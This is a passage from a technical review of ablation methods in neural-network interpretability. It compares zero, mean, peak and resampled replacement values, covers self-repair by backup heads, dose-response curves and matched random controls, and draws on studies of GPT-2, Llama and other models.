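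When the experimenter used means instead of zeros, removing head 3 raised the feature's activation by 7%, and no head in the layer changed it by more than about 14%. So one head appeared to drive the feature under zero ablation, but none did under mean ablation. Removing head 6, however, lowered a second feature's activation by about 30% under both methods.

The mean-ablation result may be the misleading one, because the experimenter took the mean over the test sequences, all of which contained a repetition. If head 3 signals "this has occurred before" in much the same way each time, its mean still carries that signal, and mean ablation can't show that the feature depends on it. Using a mean over text without repetitions would help show whether it does. The case also concerns only one feature in one layer, so it doesn't show how common such reversals are.

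Circuit studies face the same difficulty on a larger scale, because they usually ablate everything outside the circuit. Miller and colleagues compared the methods of seven earlier studies and found that no two were identical. They then re-tested a known circuit for the names task in GPT-2 small. The score is its faithfulness, meaning how well the circuit alone reproduces the intact model's behaviour:

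score = (correct logit − wrong logit, circuit alone) / (correct logit − wrong logit, intact model) × 100%

The researchers who discovered the circuit reported 87%, using means over sentences with three unrelated names. Resampling from the same kind of sentence gave lower scores than means did, but the difference was statistically significant only when Miller and colleagues ablated whole components, not single connections. The score with means also rose steadily with the number of sentences averaged, and the original study used about seven per sentence template.

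Other choices also changed the score. Ablating individual connections gave much higher scores than ablating components, with a median well over 100% when the ablation was specific to the circuit's token positions. A score that high means the circuit favours the correct name more strongly than the whole model does, so it fails to reproduce the model's behaviour. The score also depends on whether the averaging comes before or after the division. Suppose the intact model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Dividing the averages gives 100%, but averaging the two percentages, 75% and 200%, gives 137.5%. So when two studies report different scores for the same circuit, the replacement value is only one possible cause.

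Nobody knows the true circuit in a trained model, so Miller and colleagues also used tiny transformers whose weights were compiled from a known program. One of them reports, at each position, what proportion of the characters so far are "x". The only information the program uses from one of its connections is each token's position. Resampling preserves that information because the positions are the same in every input, so the connection seems unnecessary, whereas zeroing destroys the information and makes the connection seem essential.

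Earlier work scored three automatic search methods on such models, and all three seemed to make mistakes. The searches used resampling, but the answer key listed the connections needed under zero ablation. When the key matched the ablation, all three recovered the circuit perfectly. Miller and colleagues conclude that a set of prompts doesn't define a task until the researcher also specifies the ablation. In their view, researchers should use zero ablation if they want to include the mechanism that makes the model output a name at all, and mean ablation if they want only the mechanism that picks the right name.

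That advice is sound but incomplete, because it treats everything zeroing breaks as part of the task, and some of the damage may be general. García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024), in *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*, tried to shrink GPT-2 small to the parts needed for a single task, such as predicting the last letter of "CEO" after "The Chief Executive Officer (". They worked backwards from the last layer, ablating one component at a time. If ablating a component changed the model's predictions by less than a set threshold, they removed it permanently.

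At the same threshold, zero ablation generally left a larger model than mean ablation. Zero ablation could remove only about 20% of the model before accuracy collapsed, while mean ablation removed 33% and the model still got every validation example right. That model kept every MLP but only two attention heads. A version 66% smaller, with three heads and six MLPs, scored 83.6%.

They explain the difference by saying that zeros tend to push later components off-distribution, so a component can seem necessary even if the task doesn't use what it computes. The pruning results fit a second explanation equally well. Mean ablation replaces each component's output with a fixed vector, and later layers may need that vector for the task. In either case, a circuit found with zeros may include components whose only contribution is a constant.

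The amount removed also seems to matter. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) trains models further so that a behaviour runs through fewer connections, then replaces the activations on the other connections with those from an altered prompt. When the researchers used mean activations instead, circuits for a task involving Python documentation scored 0.00 in two models and 0.92 in a third. Circuits that still worked after this change generally kept most of the model's connections. The paper suggests that the choice of replacement value matters more as the number of ablated connections grows, which would make very small circuits especially hard to compare across studies.

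The choice of replacement can also change how single heads rank. *Conditional Co-Ablation* looks for backup heads, which compensate when the main heads for the names task are removed. It measures success by AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. Ranking heads by the damage caused by removing each one alone gave an AUC of 0.603 with zeros, 0.691 with resampled values, 0.699 with random values of matching mean and spread, and 0.753 with means. The paper's own ranking, which compares a head's effect before and after the main heads are removed, was stable under all four replacements.

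If two replacement values lead to two circuits, the model may still have only one mechanism. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits for a simple copying task from five small models, using rare tokens for some and common tokens for others. The circuits' connections differed, even between repeated runs on the same kind of input. Yet the circuits largely worked on one another's inputs. In all but the smallest model, a core of connections that most of the circuits shared recovered at least 99% of their performance. These differences came from the inputs and from chance, but changing the replacement value could plausibly select among equivalent circuits in the same way.

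### When the answer stays the same

Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, found a case where the replacement value made little difference. They investigated whether abilities such as mathematics or coding depend on a few attention heads. Llama-3.1-8B, one of their six models, has 1,024 heads. They needed only 100 evaluations, compared with 5,120 for a search that removes each head in turn, keeps the most damaging one removed and repeats until it has five.

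In each evaluation they zeroed a random 2% of the heads, about 20, and measured accuracy on 100 questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems. They balanced the random sets so that each head was missing about equally often. They then fitted

y = β₀ + Φx + ε

where y lists the 100 accuracies, β₀ is the baseline, and Φ is a table with a 1 wherever an evaluation removed a head and a 0 elsewhere. Each entry of x estimates the effect of removing one head, and ε is the error. With 1,024 unknowns and 100 measurements, infinitely many solutions fit, so the method (called the lasso) penalises the total size of x, which drives most entries to exactly zero. The five most negative entries are the candidate mathematics heads.

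This only works if few heads matter and their effects roughly add up. It also requires removing only a few heads at once, because removing too many harms the whole network and hides what each head contributes, as Bair and colleagues warn.

They then removed the five heads together and tested the model on the full datasets, on a separate arithmetic test, and on four general benchmarks covering common sense, reading, science and broad knowledge. They replaced the removed signal with zeros in the main experiments, but repeated this one with means. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points, with the standard deviation over four random samples of the search data.

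| Value written in | GSM8K | Arithmetic | General benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | −40.6 ± 6.8 | −60.2 ± 4.3 | −1.0 ± 0.8 |
| Mean | −36.3 ± 5.9 | −55.4 ± 9.4 | −1.0 ± 0.5 |

Putting the heads' average output back recovered only 4.3 of the 40.6 points lost on GSM8K, less than either standard deviation, so most of the loss can't be due to the missing average. Broad damage is unlikely under either method, because scores on the general benchmarks fell by only one point. An earlier study of arithmetic in the same model also provides independent evidence about the two heads that account for most of the loss. It found that one tends to attend to the first number in a sum and the other to the second.

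The agreement is narrower than it may look, because Bair and colleagues chose the five heads by zeroing. The comparison shows that removing those heads still does damage when the replacement value changes, but a search that used means throughout might have picked different heads. In describing the comparison, they also don't say which texts the mean came from.

They had also already excluded the "universal heads", on which the two methods would most likely disagree. Zeroing these heads, which are mostly in the first two layers, damages performance on nearly everything. Removing one of them from Llama-3.1-8B lowered its scores by 81.3 points on mathematics, 63.4 on coding and 37.9 on the general benchmarks. Another attends overwhelmingly to the marker at the start of the text and may help to form attention sinks. If such heads mainly supply a constant, replacing their output with its mean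 might preserve much of the model's performance, but the comparison covered only the mathematics heads.

Zero and mean ablation can also agree for much larger removals. When Li and Subramani repeated their circuit experiments with means, the accuracy drops correlated with those under zeros at 0.97 for circuits of heads and MLP blocks, and at 0.86 or 0.80 for neuron circuits, depending on the scoring method. Their main conclusion held with means. By one scoring method, the specificity gap was 1.6 points for heads and MLP blocks and 36.1 for neurons, both somewhat wider than with zeros. But the correlation only shows that the same ablations tend to do the most harm under both methods. If removing several MLP blocks breaks a model whatever replaces them, the two methods will agree even though the damage is general.

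In a much larger model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) ablated the 0.1% of neurons that contributed most to each of several kinds of task. Each group of neurons mattered more for its own kind of task than for the others, whether their activations were replaced with zeros, means or values from altered prompts, but the size of the effect varied more. In one domain, performance fell 3.7 points with zeros and 1.8 with means, while in another it fell 6.2 with zeros and 8.0 with means, so means don't always do less damage than zeros.

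The formulas above suggest that the two methods will agree when a unit's average is near zero, because they then replace its signal with almost the same value. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) found correlations of 0.988 or more in models with such averages, but only 0.541 in GPT-2, whose averages are often far from zero. Agreement when averages are near zero is weak evidence that an ablation is sound, since the researcher has in effect run the same experiment twice. Agreement would be more convincing if the study also reported averages far from zero.

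### Peak ablation

A neuron's mean activation can be a value that the neuron never takes. If a neuron outputs 0 on four inputs out of five and 10 on the fifth, its mean is 2. In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) propose peak ablation, which replaces the activation with its most common value instead, 0 in this example. To find that value, they sort the neuron's activations into narrow bins and use the midpoint of the fullest bin.

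They reason that a neuron has a resting value and departs from it when the input contains something relevant. Like Li and Janson, they attribute any difference in results between replacement constants to off-distribution effects, not lost information, and they expect the resting value to cause the least disturbance. Finding the peak value takes only a count of activations, without the search that the optimised constant requires.

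One study compared three replacement values (peaks, means and zeros) by ablating randomly chosen neurons inside the attention heads of four models, in steps of 10% until all were ablated. Mistral 7B, a language model, predicted the next token correctly 60.1% of the time when intact. With half the neurons ablated, it scored 51.3% with peak values, 49.7% with means and 48.0% with zeros. On average, peak values are never closer to the original activations than means are, so this is a small example of a larger change doing less harm. The advantage was modest, and in an image model the results for the three constants were statistically indistinguishable. In RoBERTa, a model that fills in missing words, peak values did worst of the three at 90% ablation, with 6.4% accuracy against 11.2% for zeros.

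Resampling was far more damaging in Mistral, with accuracy between 17.9% and 27.0% when half the neurons were resampled. But Pochinkov and colleagues took the new values from random characters, random tokens or machine-generated text, so these figures are weak evidence about resampling from a closely matched prompt.

Peak ablation still sets each neuron separately, so it can combine values that never occur together, which is the problem Grant and colleagues described. Also, when a neuron has two peaks of nearly equal height, a slight change in the reference data can switch the replacement value from one peak to the other.

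### Retraining after removal

Another way to deal with off-distribution states is to train a network on them. Sara Hooker and colleagues did this in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) with a test called ROAR, or "remove and retrain". The test compares methods that rank the pixels of an image by their importance to a classifier. If deleting the top-ranked pixels lowers accuracy, the result is ambiguous, since the classifier may fail only because the damaged images look unlike its training data. Hooker and colleagues therefore deleted the pixels from both the training and test images before training a new classifier. Because this classifier has learned from damaged images, a drop in its accuracy is much better evidence that the deleted pixels held useful information.

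The same idea applies to internal parts. A researcher could remove a head, retrain the network and see how much of the ability returns. This separates lost information from distribution shift better than any choice of constant, but it tests whether the network can learn to do the task without the head, while interpretability researchers usually want to explain the original network. Suppose two heads carry the same signal and the original network reads only the first. Removing that head destroys the ability, but after retraining, the network reads the second head and performs as well as before. The task can be done without the first head, even though the original network depended on it. Li and Janson's optimised constant avoids much of this problem because it adjusts only the replacement value and leaves the network's weights unchanged.

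## How does the effect change as more is removed?

If a network carries the same information in several places, removing one of them may have no visible effect. Researchers often respond by removing more, and each increase brings the ablation closer to general damage. How the effect grows with the amount removed therefore matters for both small and large ablations.

### Redundancy at low doses

*Conditional Co-Ablation* uses a two-part network to show how completely redundancy can hide a part's role. In simplified form, the network's score for the right answer is

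score = q + (1 − q)b

where q and b are the outputs of two parts, and both equal 1 in the intact network.

| Part removed (set to 0) | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| b | 1 |
| q | 1 |
| Both | 0 |

Removing either part alone changes nothing, so each looks useless, but the network loses the answer when both are removed. *Conditional Co-Ablation* points out that no measurement of part b alone in the intact network can distinguish it from a part that does nothing.

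Removing more parts at random is a poor way to overcome redundancy. Suppose three of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small carry copies of the same signal. If a researcher removes a random half of the heads, the chance of removing all three copies is only about 12%. For an even chance, the researcher would have to remove about 115 heads, and few of the model's abilities would survive that.

### The Hydra effect

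Redundant copies may be equally active all the time, but later layers can also change what they do after an ablation. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues called this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when it lost one. They studied a seven-billion-weight language model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport a named athlete plays. They ablated one layer's attention or MLP output at a time, replacing it with the corresponding output from other prompts.

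One study compared two measures of each layer's importance. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's top word while everything else stays fixed. The total effect is how far that logit falls when the layer is ablated and the outputs of later layers can change in response. The total effect was smaller than the direct effect for most layers and prompts, although we might expect it to be larger because an ablation can also disrupt later layers.

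The later layers partly compensated in two ways. In the examples McGrath and colleagues examined closely, a later attention layer increased its contribution to the top word. Some late MLPs normally lower the top word's logit, and they lowered it less once the attention layer that promoted the word was gone. When a middle layer was removed, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. If a layer directly contributes 2 points to the logit, a 70% repair leaves a drop of 0.6, and the layer looks less than a third as important as it was in the intact model.

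The repair was incomplete at every layer past the 13th of 32, so ablating a single layer was still somewhat informative. The model had been trained without dropout, a method that randomly switches off parts of a network during training and that earlier researchers had suspected of causing such backups. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training may occasionally break components by accident and so favour networks that tolerate the loss.

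### Removing the backups too

Earlier work on the names task in GPT-2 small had identified three main heads that write the correct name and eight backup heads. In the main experiment of *Conditional Co-Ablation*, zeroing the three main heads lowered the margin between the two names only from 2.57 to 2.29, but the contributions of individual heads changed far more.

| Heads | Direct contribution, intact | After removing the main heads | Change |
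|---|---|---|---|
| 3 main heads | +2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| 8 backup heads | +0.57 | +1.68 | +1.11 |
| 133 other heads | −0.77 | +0.39 | +1.17 |

Heads other than the backups account for slightly more than half of the recovery, although the paper emphasises the growth of the backups. As a group, these other heads had been reducing the margin in favour of the correct name, and they stopped doing so when the main heads were removed. The backups' response also mattered, since the margin fell by a further 0.57 when the researchers removed the main heads and froze the backups at their normal outputs.

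Some of this response could arise because normalisation magnifies what remains when part of the residual stream is removed. To test this, the researchers held the normalisation factors at their values from the intact network. The backups' importance still grew about 81% as much as before, so rescaling explains only a small part of the growth.

They also scaled the main heads down gradually and measured the size of the backups' output relative to its intact level.

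| Share of the main heads' output removed | Backup heads | Random heads |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 25% | 1.038 | 1.002 |
| 50% | 1.077 | 1.003 |
| 75% | 1.114 | 1.005 |
| 100% | 1.150 | 1.006 |

Each step raised the backups' output by almost the same amount. If the backups switched on only after a serious loss, their output would have stayed near 1.000 at first and then jumped. But these figures are averages over eight heads and many prompts, so heads that switch on at different points could produce the same smooth rise.

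The paper's own ranking, which looks for heads whose effect grows once the main heads are gone, is useful but imperfect, since only four of its top eight heads were among the eight known backups. (The known list may itself be incomplete.)

Removing the main and known backup heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. Redundancy would produce such an excess, but general damage could too, because small disturbances can accumulate. Redundancy is the better explanation here because the ablation covered only 11 of 144 heads and changed the model's predictions on unrelated text less than removing the main heads plus eight random ones did. Targeting the known backups exposed the hidden role with far less ablation than random removal would have needed.

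### The dose of a fixed value

In these experiments the researchers chose the strength of the ablation. When they write in a zero or a mean instead, the data determine the strength, which is the main argument of Ahmad and colleagues. Their formula for the dose of a written-in value v was

λ(v) = 2(m − v)/Δ

where m is the pair's midpoint and Δ is the partner's value minus the original one, so +1 leaves the unit unchanged, 0 removes the difference and −1 reverses it.

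Suppose a unit's activation is 3 on a true statement and 1 on the matching false one. The midpoint m is then 2 and Δ is −2, so zeroing the unit on the true statement gives a dose of 2 × 2/(−2) = −2. If the activations are 2.1 and 1.9, m is still 2 but Δ is only −0.2, so zeroing the unit gives a dose of −20. When the false statement is tested instead, Δ changes sign and the doses become +2 and +20. In that case, zeroing the unit exaggerates the signal for "false" that it was meant to remove.

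Using the mean lowers the typical dose but doesn't control it for every pair. If the mean over the reference set is 2.3, the dose on the true statement is +0.3 for the first pair and +3 for the second. Ahmad and colleagues found the same pattern in two of the main heads for the names task. Mean ablation had a median dose close to 0 for both heads, as intended, but the dose fell outside the range from −1 to +1 for 8% of the pairs in one head and 40% in the other. In their true-or-false task, some doses from mean ablation reached 5.1 in size.

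A different problem with resampling is that the dose depends on which prompt supplies the replacement. It is near +1, with almost no effect, when the replacement comes from a similar prompt with the same answer, and near −1, a full reversal, when it comes from one with the opposite answer. The average dose over many resamples may be close to 0 even though few individual runs have a dose near 0.

Ahmad and colleagues call the range from −1 to +1 the window of naturally occurring values, because it runs from the unit's activation on one prompt of the pair to its activation on the other. A dose far outside the window means the ablation is out of proportion to the signal under study, but it doesn't measure how much the network is disturbed overall. In the example, zeroing moves the activation by 3 for the first pair and by 2.1 for the second, even though the second dose is ten times as large.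 A value outside one pair's window may also be normal on another prompt.

### A straight line inside the window

Ahmad and colleagues then measured how later parts of the network respond to different doses. They used the same four language models and true-or-false statements as before, and measured the margin between the logits for the right and wrong verdicts. In each model they dosed one or two neurons, which they call the core. They tested later neurons and directions whose output promotes or suppresses words such as "true", "lie" or "wrong". They selected these units from the weights alone, before running any ablation.

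Each measurement took two interventions. The researchers first set the core to a chosen dose. They then swapped one later unit's activation for the value it has on the partner statement, with the core there at the mirror-image dose. The amount by which the swap lowers the margin is the unit's contribution, E. A positive E means the unit supports the right verdict, and a negative one means it opposes it. Inside the window, E follows a nearly straight line:

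E(λ) = own + γλ

Here *own* is the unit's contribution when the core carries no information about the verdict, and γ is how strongly the contribution depends on the core. If γ is positive, the unit passes on the core's signal, and Ahmad and colleagues call it a relay. If γ is negative, they call it a counterweight, because its contribution rises as the core's signal is removed.

For one neuron in Gemma-2-9B, the fitted line is roughly E = −0.20 − 0.65λ. The neuron's contribution to the right verdict is −0.85 in the intact model (λ = 1), −0.20 when the core's signal is gone (λ = 0), and +0.45 at λ = −1. A researcher who compared only the first two values would see a 0.65 improvement after the ablation and might call it a repair.

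Of 81 units that could receive the core's signal, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, 52 of them counterweights and 16 relays. That ratio may not hold for the models as a whole, because the researchers tested only units connected with words about truth.

They fitted each line to doses of +1, 0 and −1, then ran the experiment at +½ and −½ to test its predictions. The line's typical error was 9% of the unit's full range of response, and it explained between 65% and 91% of the variation, depending on the model. The line needed separate values of *own* for true and false statements. With a single shared value, the predictions for one model, Mistral, were worse than guessing each unit's average.

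The test is limited because both new doses lie between doses already used to fit the line. Ahmad and colleagues also predicted the same points by interpolating between neighbouring measurements, which reduced the squared error, scaled by the precision of each measurement, to about a quarter of the line's. A curve with a quadratic term reduced it to about a sixth. The response is therefore smooth and close to straight, with a small but measurable bend. Only doses outside the window could properly test the straight line, and it fails there because the responses level off past −1 and the line predicts more change than occurs.

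Zeroing a unit can easily produce such a dose. If the line held everywhere, a dose of −2 would change a counterweight's contribution three times as much as a dose of 0, because it is three units from the intact value of +1 instead of one. Saturation makes the change smaller, by an amount that can't be calculated from the line. It is therefore hard to compare two zero ablations at different doses outside the window, even in the same model.

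### Was the repair already there?

The linear relationship offers a different explanation for self-repair. If a counterweight responds in proportion to a signal it receives all the time, it doesn't need to detect damage or switch on. Removing the core releases a response that was already built into the weights. Ahmad and colleagues argue that earlier studies couldn't detect this because deletion tests only one level of removal, which isn't enough to distinguish a response that switches on from one that changes in proportion to the amount removed.

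The weights give some support for this. For each later unit, the researchers measured how closely the direction the core writes to aligns with the direction the unit reads from. In all four models, better-aligned units tended to have steeper slopes, with rank correlations from 0.55 to 0.82. Researchers could use this alignment to guess, before ablating anything, which units will appear to compensate. The measure doesn't distinguish counterweights from relays, and it misses connections that run through attention patterns.

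On the names task, they set two of GPT-2 small's main heads to different doses and measured ten heads in later layers. Seven of the ten, all counterweights, responded linearly to the dose. One head, known for suppressing whatever name the model is about to give, had a slope of −0.886, seven times as steep as the next steepest. The nearly even steps in the *Conditional Co-Ablation* table and the large contribution from heads that merely stopped opposing the correct name also fit this account better than a sudden switch.

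The two papers report different results for at least one head. *Conditional Co-Ablation* uses head 6 of layer 10 as its example of a dormant backup, because the head's direct contribution to the correct name rises from 0.07 to 0.21 when the main heads are removed. Ahmad and colleagues found no reliable slope for the same head. The difference may come from the methods, since *Conditional Co-Ablation* removes three heads and measures the backup's direct contribution, while Ahmad and colleagues change two heads and swap the backup's activation. With different reference values, Ahmad and colleagues found reliable slopes for all ten heads, so it is uncertain which heads respond and which don't.

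Their account also allows for a backup that really is silent before the ablation. In the two-part network above, b contributes nothing while q = 1, yet its contribution of 1 − q grows linearly as q falls. A linear response is therefore evidence against a threshold, but it doesn't prove that a unit was contributing before the ablation. Ahmad and colleagues also acknowledge that their results can't rule out units elsewhere that have almost no connection to the core in the intact model and become active only after an ablation.

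The evidence is also narrow, covering one true-or-false task, read at a single answer token, and ten heads in one small model on a second task. Nobody has shown that the response stays proportional when a model writes whole sentences, where each altered word changes the input for the next. There is good evidence for a proportional response on these two tasks, but the claim that it explains self-repair in general goes well beyond that evidence.

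### Heavy damage in a picture-naming test

At the other end of the scale, Yang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns*, damaged a model until it could name almost nothing. They were studying aphasia, the loss of language after a brain injury such as a stroke, using a standard clinical test in which patients name 175 pictures. The model, LLaVA 1.6, accepts images as well as text. Before it was damaged, it named 158 of the pictures correctly, and the experiments used only those.

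Unlike the ablations above, the damage was to the model's weights. The researchers chose one of 40 layers and a random share of its units, from 10% to 100%, and replaced every weight w connected to those units with

w(1 + ε)

where ε is a random number with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. They used ten noise levels, from σ = 1.1 to σ = 2.0. With 50 random repeats of each combination, this made 200,000 runs.

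To put the results on one scale, Yang and colleagues multiplied the noise level by the share of units affected. Noise with a σ of 1.5 on half the units, for example, has a severity of 0.75. The share of correct answers fell from 96.5% at the lowest severity to 0.6% at the highest, crossing 50% at a severity of 0.73.

The kinds of error also changed. Under light damage, the model might say "corn" for peas, a wrong but related word. Under heavier damage it produced strings such as "sassd" for a tractor, and above a severity of 1.21 these made-up words outnumbered correct answers. An accuracy curve doesn't distinguish these errors, but "corn" suggests that the model still roughly recognised the picture, while "sassd" suggests that it could no longer produce words reliably. A shift from related words to made-up ones is therefore a useful warning of general damage, although this study didn't test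 any other ability to confirm it.

The same severity did very different amounts of harm in different layers, so no single severity marks the point where the whole model begins to fail. Averaged over all noise levels and shares, accuracy was 20.2% when the damage was in the first layer and 71.9% when it was in the last. As damage to late layers increased, the errors moved gradually from related words to made-up ones, while damage to early layers made the model collapse much sooner into made-up words or no answer.

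Combining the noise level and the share of units affected into one number hides another difference. With half the units affected, accuracy declined gradually as the noise rose, and several kinds of error appeared. With 80% affected, accuracy fell faster and with fewer intermediate stages. These results suggest that a strong change to a few units isn't equivalent to a weaker change to many, even when the product of noise and share is the same.

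At these levels, graded noise is no gentler than eliminating units outright. Setting a weight to zero changes it by its own size, while the noise changes it by a root-mean-square average of σ times its size, so even the lowest setting changed a typical weight slightly more than deletion would have. The noise also reversed the sign of about 18% of the affected weights at σ = 1.1 and about 31% at σ = 2.0.

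Noise preserves the average. When a unit sums many weighted inputs, the random errors partly cancel, so the sum can survive a good deal of noise if the inputs mostly agree. Elimination removes the signal but adds nothing. If every weight in a layer were zero, the layer would write nothing and the residual stream would pass through unchanged, whereas if every weight were heavily scrambled, the layer would write a largely random vector that all later layers have to read. Zeroing everything could therefore do less harm than noise, and a dose curve for one method can't substitute for a dose curve for the other.

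Other aphasia studies remove selected parts entirely. Yang and colleagues describe work that ablates specialised experts in mixture-of-experts models to imitate two types of aphasia. Those studies differ from Yang and colleagues' own study in the model, how the parts were chosen and the kind of damage, so comparing the results can't isolate the effect of graded noise.

For 97.8% of 278 patients in the study, at least one run matched the patient's pattern of answers in six or more of seven categories, within the variation normally seen when a person takes the test twice. But these matches were the best out of 200,000 runs. With only five settings drawn at random, 34.9% of patients had such a match, compared with 25.8% when the count in each category was drawn independently. The errors have some real structure, but much less than the 97.8% figure implies.

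Restricting the damage to units especially active during picture naming changed the rate of good matches by only about one percentage point. A damaged model can therefore resemble a patient with a particular language deficit even if the damage did not target language-specific parts.

### Curves that change direction

Removing more parts doesn't always produce a larger effect in the same direction, partly because some parts work against the answer being measured. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, removing three randomly chosen heads from GPT-2 small raised the margin for the correct name by 0.15 on average. If a researcher removes heads that work against the answer before removing helpful ones, the model will seem to improve before it gets worse.

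A unit can also receive the same signal by more than one route. On the names task, Ahmad and colleagues found one late head whose contribution fell and then rose as the dose changed, all within the window. This late head received the core's signal largely through the suppressing head with the very steep slope. When they held the suppressing head at a set dose along with the core, the late head's response became nearly straight. The bend came from the suppressing head, which had been free to respond, and not from general damage.

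A measure of damage can rise and then fall because one kind of failure replaces another. In one part of their analysis, Yang and colleagues report that missing answers were most common at intermediate severities and declined as made-up words became more frequent. Elsewhere they say that missing answers dominate at the highest noise levels, so it is unclear what happens to this measure at the highest severities. If a researcher counted only missing answers as damage, a decline would look like recovery even while the model was producing more made-up words.

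General damage can also push a measure towards a middle value, such as 50% on a yes-or-no question. Suppose an ablation moves the rate of "yes" answers a fraction f of the way from its starting value s to a middle value c. The change is then

change = f(c − s)

which is positive if s is below c and negative if s is above it. With c = 50% and f = ½, a model that starts at 90% falls to 70%, while one that starts at 20% rises to 35%. A researcher who tested only the first model could conclude that the removed part encourages "yes", and one who tested only the second could conclude that it discourages it. Both would be wrong if the ablation had simply made the answers more random.

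This matters most when researchers ablate part of a model they have already altered, because the earlier change sets the starting value. They can check for it by applying the same ablation from several starting points. If the measured effect changes sign near the middle value, the part probably doesn't have a fixed role in supporting either answer.

### Where does damage begin?

When performance is plotted against the amount removed, a sharp bend in the curve can come from choices unrelated to how the network fails, such as the order of removal. The bend alone therefore doesn't show that smaller removals are safe. Suppose four units contribute 4, 2, 1 and 1 to a score, and their contributions add up.

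| Units removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest first | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Smallest first | 8 | 7 | 6 | 4 | 0 |

The first curve drops at once and then flattens, while the second stays high and then collapses. Both curves come from the same network, and the only thing that has gone wrong in it is the loss of the four contributions.

Whether the effect appears to accelerate also depends on how a researcher measures the dose. When *Conditional Co-Ablation* reduced the strength of all three main heads together, the backups' output rose in nearly equal steps to 1.150. When it removed the same heads completely, one after another, the output rose from the same starting point to 1.031, 1.082 and then 1.150, with each step larger than the last.

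A measure with a cut-off can make a steady decline look sudden. If every prompt starts with a margin of 2.2 and each removal lowers it by 0.5, the margins after five successive removals are 1.7, 1.2, 0.7, 0.2 and −0.3. Accuracy stays at 100% for the first four removals and falls to zero at the fifth. Averaging can make sudden declines look gradual. If ten prompts each fail suddenly, but each after a different amount has been removed, their average declines in ten small steps. The overall curves in the picture-naming study average over 40 layers with very different tolerances, so their gradual slope doesn't show that any one layer fails gradually.

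Despite these problems, a curve is much more informative than a single ablation. If the effect is already present at small doses and grows in proportion, general breakdown at the highest dose can't be the whole explanation. If the effect appears only at the highest dose, redundancy and general damage are both possible, and removing the suspected backups at a low dose can help tell them apart. Once the response departs from the line it followed at small doses, those doses no longer predict the effect of larger ones. The departure alone doesn't show whether the network is breaking down or a single unit has reached its limit.

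To find where damage begins, researchers need to measure at least one other ability, which the ablation should not affect, at the same doses. If the ability under study falls while the other holds steady, the loss is unlikely to be general. Once both are falling, a larger drop in the ability under study is not enough to show how much of the loss is specific. The range of doses at which only the studied ability falls depends on the layer, the replacement value and the task, so a dose that is safe in one study may not be safe in another.

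## What does a comparison with random removal rule out?

Researchers often check an ablation by removing an equal number of randomly chosen parts and comparing the damage. This check is a matched random control, and its result is a difference:

excess = effect of the targeted removal − average effect of the random removals

If removing the chosen parts does about as much harm as removing the same number at random, there is little reason to think the chosen parts have a special role. If it does much more harm, that shows it matters which parts the researcher removed, not only how many. But those parts may matter because everything the network does depends on them.

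Suppose a network has 1,000 units and one of them is essential to every task. A researcher selects 10 units that seem related to translation, and the essential one is among them. Removing the 10 destroys translation along with everything else. A random set of 10 contains the essential unit only 1% of the time, so nearly all the random removals do no harm, and the difference in damage between the selected set and the random sets is as large as it could be. Neuron 7003 in Llama-7B, whose output the super weight multiplies, is a real unit of this kind. A method that favours highly active units could easily select it, while a few small random sets would almost certainly miss it.

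Finding that targeted removal does only slightly more damage than random removal can also mislead. If a function depends on most of a network's units, a random set will contain many of them, so removing that set will damage the function too.

The number of random sets also matters. If the targeted set were no different from a random one, removing it would still do more harm than removing any of the N random sets with probability 1/(N + 1), which is 25% with three random sets and 5% with 19. A wide gap in harm between the targeted set and the random sets is stronger evidence than this probability suggests, but three or four random sets provide little evidence about rare combinations whose removal does great harm.

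### What researchers can match

A random set can equal the targeted one in several respects, and each answers a different objection.

| What the researcher matches | Objection it answers | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Number of units | Removing any set of this many units would do the same | How large or active the units are |
| Number of weights | The targeted part was simply bigger | How the weights are arranged |
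| Layer | Any damage at this depth would do the same | Which units within the layer are active |
| Norm removed | Any change of this length would do the same | The direction of the change |
| Variance carried | Removing any signal that varies this much would do the same | What the signal is about |

Some of these properties are hard to match. No random set of activations in LLaMA2-7B could match the norm of the massive ones, because no others in the layer are nearly as large. The researcher would have to add a random vector of the same norm instead, which is a different kind of ablation. Matching layer, size and variance all at once can also make the comparison uninformative, because the random set may consist largely of the same units as the targeted one.

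### Amnesic probing and LEACE

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021) used an early and influential version of this control in *Amnesic Probing*. They tested whether BERT, a Google language model that fills in missing words, uses properties such as part of speech when it predicts a word. They removed each property with iterative nullspace projection, repeating the procedure until new probes could no longer detect it. They then removed the same number of random directions and compared BERT's predictions. For some properties, the procedure removed several hundred of the 768 directions in BERT's vectors, and removing that many random directions also did serious damage. Without the control, they would have attributed all the damage to the loss of the property.

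Removing the same number of random directions usually doesn't remove the same amount of variance. Suppose the activations have 1,000 dimensions and belong to two equally common classes, such as nouns and verbs. Within each class the variance is 1 in every direction, and the two class averages are 6 apart. Along the line between them, each class average is 3 from the overall average, so the variance in that direction is 1 + 3² = 10. The total variance is 999 + 10 = 1,009, so a random direction has a variance of about 1 on average. Projecting out the direction that separates the classes therefore removes about ten times as much variance as projecting out a random one. The mismatch can be much larger in real networks, where a few directions often account for most of the variance.

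A researcher could respond by looking for random directions that carry more variance. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, instead make the targeted edit as small as possible. For a yes-or-no concept, their edit is

r(x) = x − c · [cᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [cᵀΣ⁻¹c]

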